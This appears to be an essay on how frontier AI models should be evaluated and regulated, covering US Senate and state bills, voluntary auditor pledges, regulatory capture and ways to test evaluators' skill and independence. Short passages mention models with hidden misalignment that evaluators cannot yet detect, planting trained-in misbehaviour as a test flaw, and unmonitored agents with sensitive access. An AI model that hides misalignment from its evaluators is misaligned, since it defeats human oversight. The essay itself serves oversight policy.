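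The NSA knows a great deal about cyberattacks and can test models against secret threats, but it may be unable to publish its findings. A civilian agency could explain its decisions more openly, but it would need help from people with security clearances to test for the worst dangers. The public would have more reason to trust a secret test if a second body, such as a congressional committee with access to classified material, could examine the results.

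Three Senate negotiators have been working on a bill that would give developers a duty of care, a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, reported that companies would have to show that they were taking reasonable precautions. The commerce secretary might be able to ask them for proof, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

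Showing that precautions are reasonable is easier than showing that a model is safe. A developer could follow the best practice in its industry and still release a dangerous model, because nobody in the industry knows how to make it safe. Companies that are careless compared with their competitors would violate a duty to take reasonable precautions, but the duty would do less to reduce a risk that all of them share.

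The bill's power to block unsafe models would depend on testing, and two senior Democrats disagree about who should do it. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) reports that Senator Amy Klobuchar thinks developers should have to work with government experts to verify and test their models. Senator Maria Cantwell wants the most powerful models tested by scientists at the national laboratories, whose work includes nuclear weapons. Cantwell's proposal puts more distance between developer and tester. Klobuchar's could make more use of the developer's knowledge, but the government's experts might end up checking the company's tests instead of running their own.

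The draft would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of these risks, so no state could step in if the federal evaluator turned out to be weak. By late September the talks had stalled, and Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election (Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Newsquawk relayed a report by Punchbowl, a political news outlet, that disagreements with Anthropic had put an agreement on hold.

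A discussion draft in the House would require less. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* reports that the draft would make large frontier developers publish a safety plan and would bar states from regulating how companies build their models.

States have started to require outside assessors. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* (2026) describes an Illinois bill that would mandate third-party audits, which California's SB 53 does not require. California's legislature also passed SB 813, which would create a process for designating qualified organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405, which would make AI auditors register and meet standards of independence. OpenAI supported both, along with one bill on children's chatbots and another on biological threats. Stanciuc reported that Governor Gavin Newsom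 had signed two of the four.

The White House has secured only voluntary promises. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month. They also promised to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by the end of January and to aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. No deadline requires the auditors to finish their work, so a company could keep its promise to hire them by signing a contract on December 31. The announcement also gives the auditors no power to delay a release.

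### Rules written by the companies they regulate

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Capture happens when a regulator ends up serving the industry it oversees. Stanciuc made a milder complaint, that a company asking for regulation usually wants it done in a particular way.

The usual complaint, that big companies want rules small ones cannot afford, is weaker against Anthropic's framework than against a general licensing scheme. A startup with $10 million in revenue would not have to comply unless it also spent over $1 billion a year on research. Anthropic also did not invent the casualty figure in the House draft bill, which is similar to the one in California's SB 53. That law had already defined catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in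 damage. But Anthropic had helped to pass SB 53, so it may have influenced the definition before the House bill was drafted.

The framework's choice of risks deserves more suspicion. It leaves out most of the harms that people can already count, such as biased decisions and chatbots that encourage self-harm. An evaluator could give a company a perfect review on all four of the framework's risks while its chatbot was harming thousands of users. Anthropic can reasonably reply that a law on catastrophic risk need not cover everything, and the framework would leave states free to deal with other harms. Lawmakers should still not treat a clean report on biological weapons as a finding that a product is safe.

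Companies also write the thresholds in their own safety policies. The August risk report noted that Anthropic had updated its threshold for automated AI research since the previous report. There may have been good reasons, since an early threshold can turn out to measure the wrong thing. But a company that writes the limit, revises it and decides whether its models have crossed it acts as both legislator and judge. METR's disagreement in November about whether the models had crossed the early warning threshold shows why someone other than the company should decide whether a threshold has been crossed.

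A company's account of itself can still be candid. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger Zvi, lists topics from Anthropic's August report, including unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources, and training on misaligned behaviour during a production run. Few companies would volunteer such things. Regulators should want to keep that candour, which may disappear if every admission leads to a fine. Aviation addresses this partly by protecting people who promptly report their own mistakes, and an AI law could protect prompt reports of incidents in the same way while still punishing concealment.

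Government's weakness is that it may have too few qualified people. If a proper review takes six evaluators six weeks, an agency with 24 evaluators can complete about 35 reviews a year. If the six companies in the White House accord each released a significant new version every month, the agency would receive 72 a year. The June order allows the government up to 30 days with a model, so none of these reviews would finish in time.

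The agency could respond by reviewing only models that are much more capable than their predecessors, or by checking a random sample of private evaluators' work. It could also start the review period only once the developer has handed over everything the agency needs. If it rushed its reviews instead, it would have legal authority over decisions it did not understand, as the FAA did with Boeing.

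### How to tell whether a judge is any good

Governments could test evaluators before relying on them. A licensing body could prepare 40 safety files, put a serious hidden flaw in 20 of them, and ask an evaluator to identify those 20. Finding 18 would suggest a true detection rate between about 68% and 99%. The evaluator would also have to clear most of the files without planted flaws, since rejecting every file would catch every flaw. For frontier models, the planted flaws could include training the model to misbehave in ways the evaluator doesn't know about.

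Nobody can yet find certain flaws, and METR's doubts about its own methods suggest that hidden misalignment may be one of them. If every evaluator failed the test, a regulator would learn that no private review could support a claim that a model was aligned, which would be worth knowing before Congress wrote those reviews into law.

Independence is harder to test directly, but economists have run an experiment on it. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) studied 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. The plants normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. In the second year, the researchers also paid these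 auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the normal system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely pass a plant, and the plants cut their pollution. This is good evidence for the remedies in Anthropic's framework, but the experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much random assignment achieved by itself. The researchers could also check an auditor's reading by measuring the same chimney again. Nobody can yet measure a frontier model's risk of catastrophe that way, so repeat checks of AI evaluators would have to focus on things like test scores and monitoring records.

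A regulator could run a similar comparison on AI audits by letting companies choose evaluators for some reviews, assigning evaluators at random for others, and seeing which group reported more problems. If the results were much the same, there would be less reason to worry about company-chosen evaluators. If assigned evaluators found twice as many serious faults in similar systems, the government should stop letting companies choose.

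Regulators could also survey evaluators anonymously about whether anyone had pressed them to soften a finding or threatened to withdraw their access. In 2016, two years before the first 737 MAX crash, Boeing asked its own safety representatives a similar question. According to the House committee's report, 39% of those who responded said they had experienced undue pressure.
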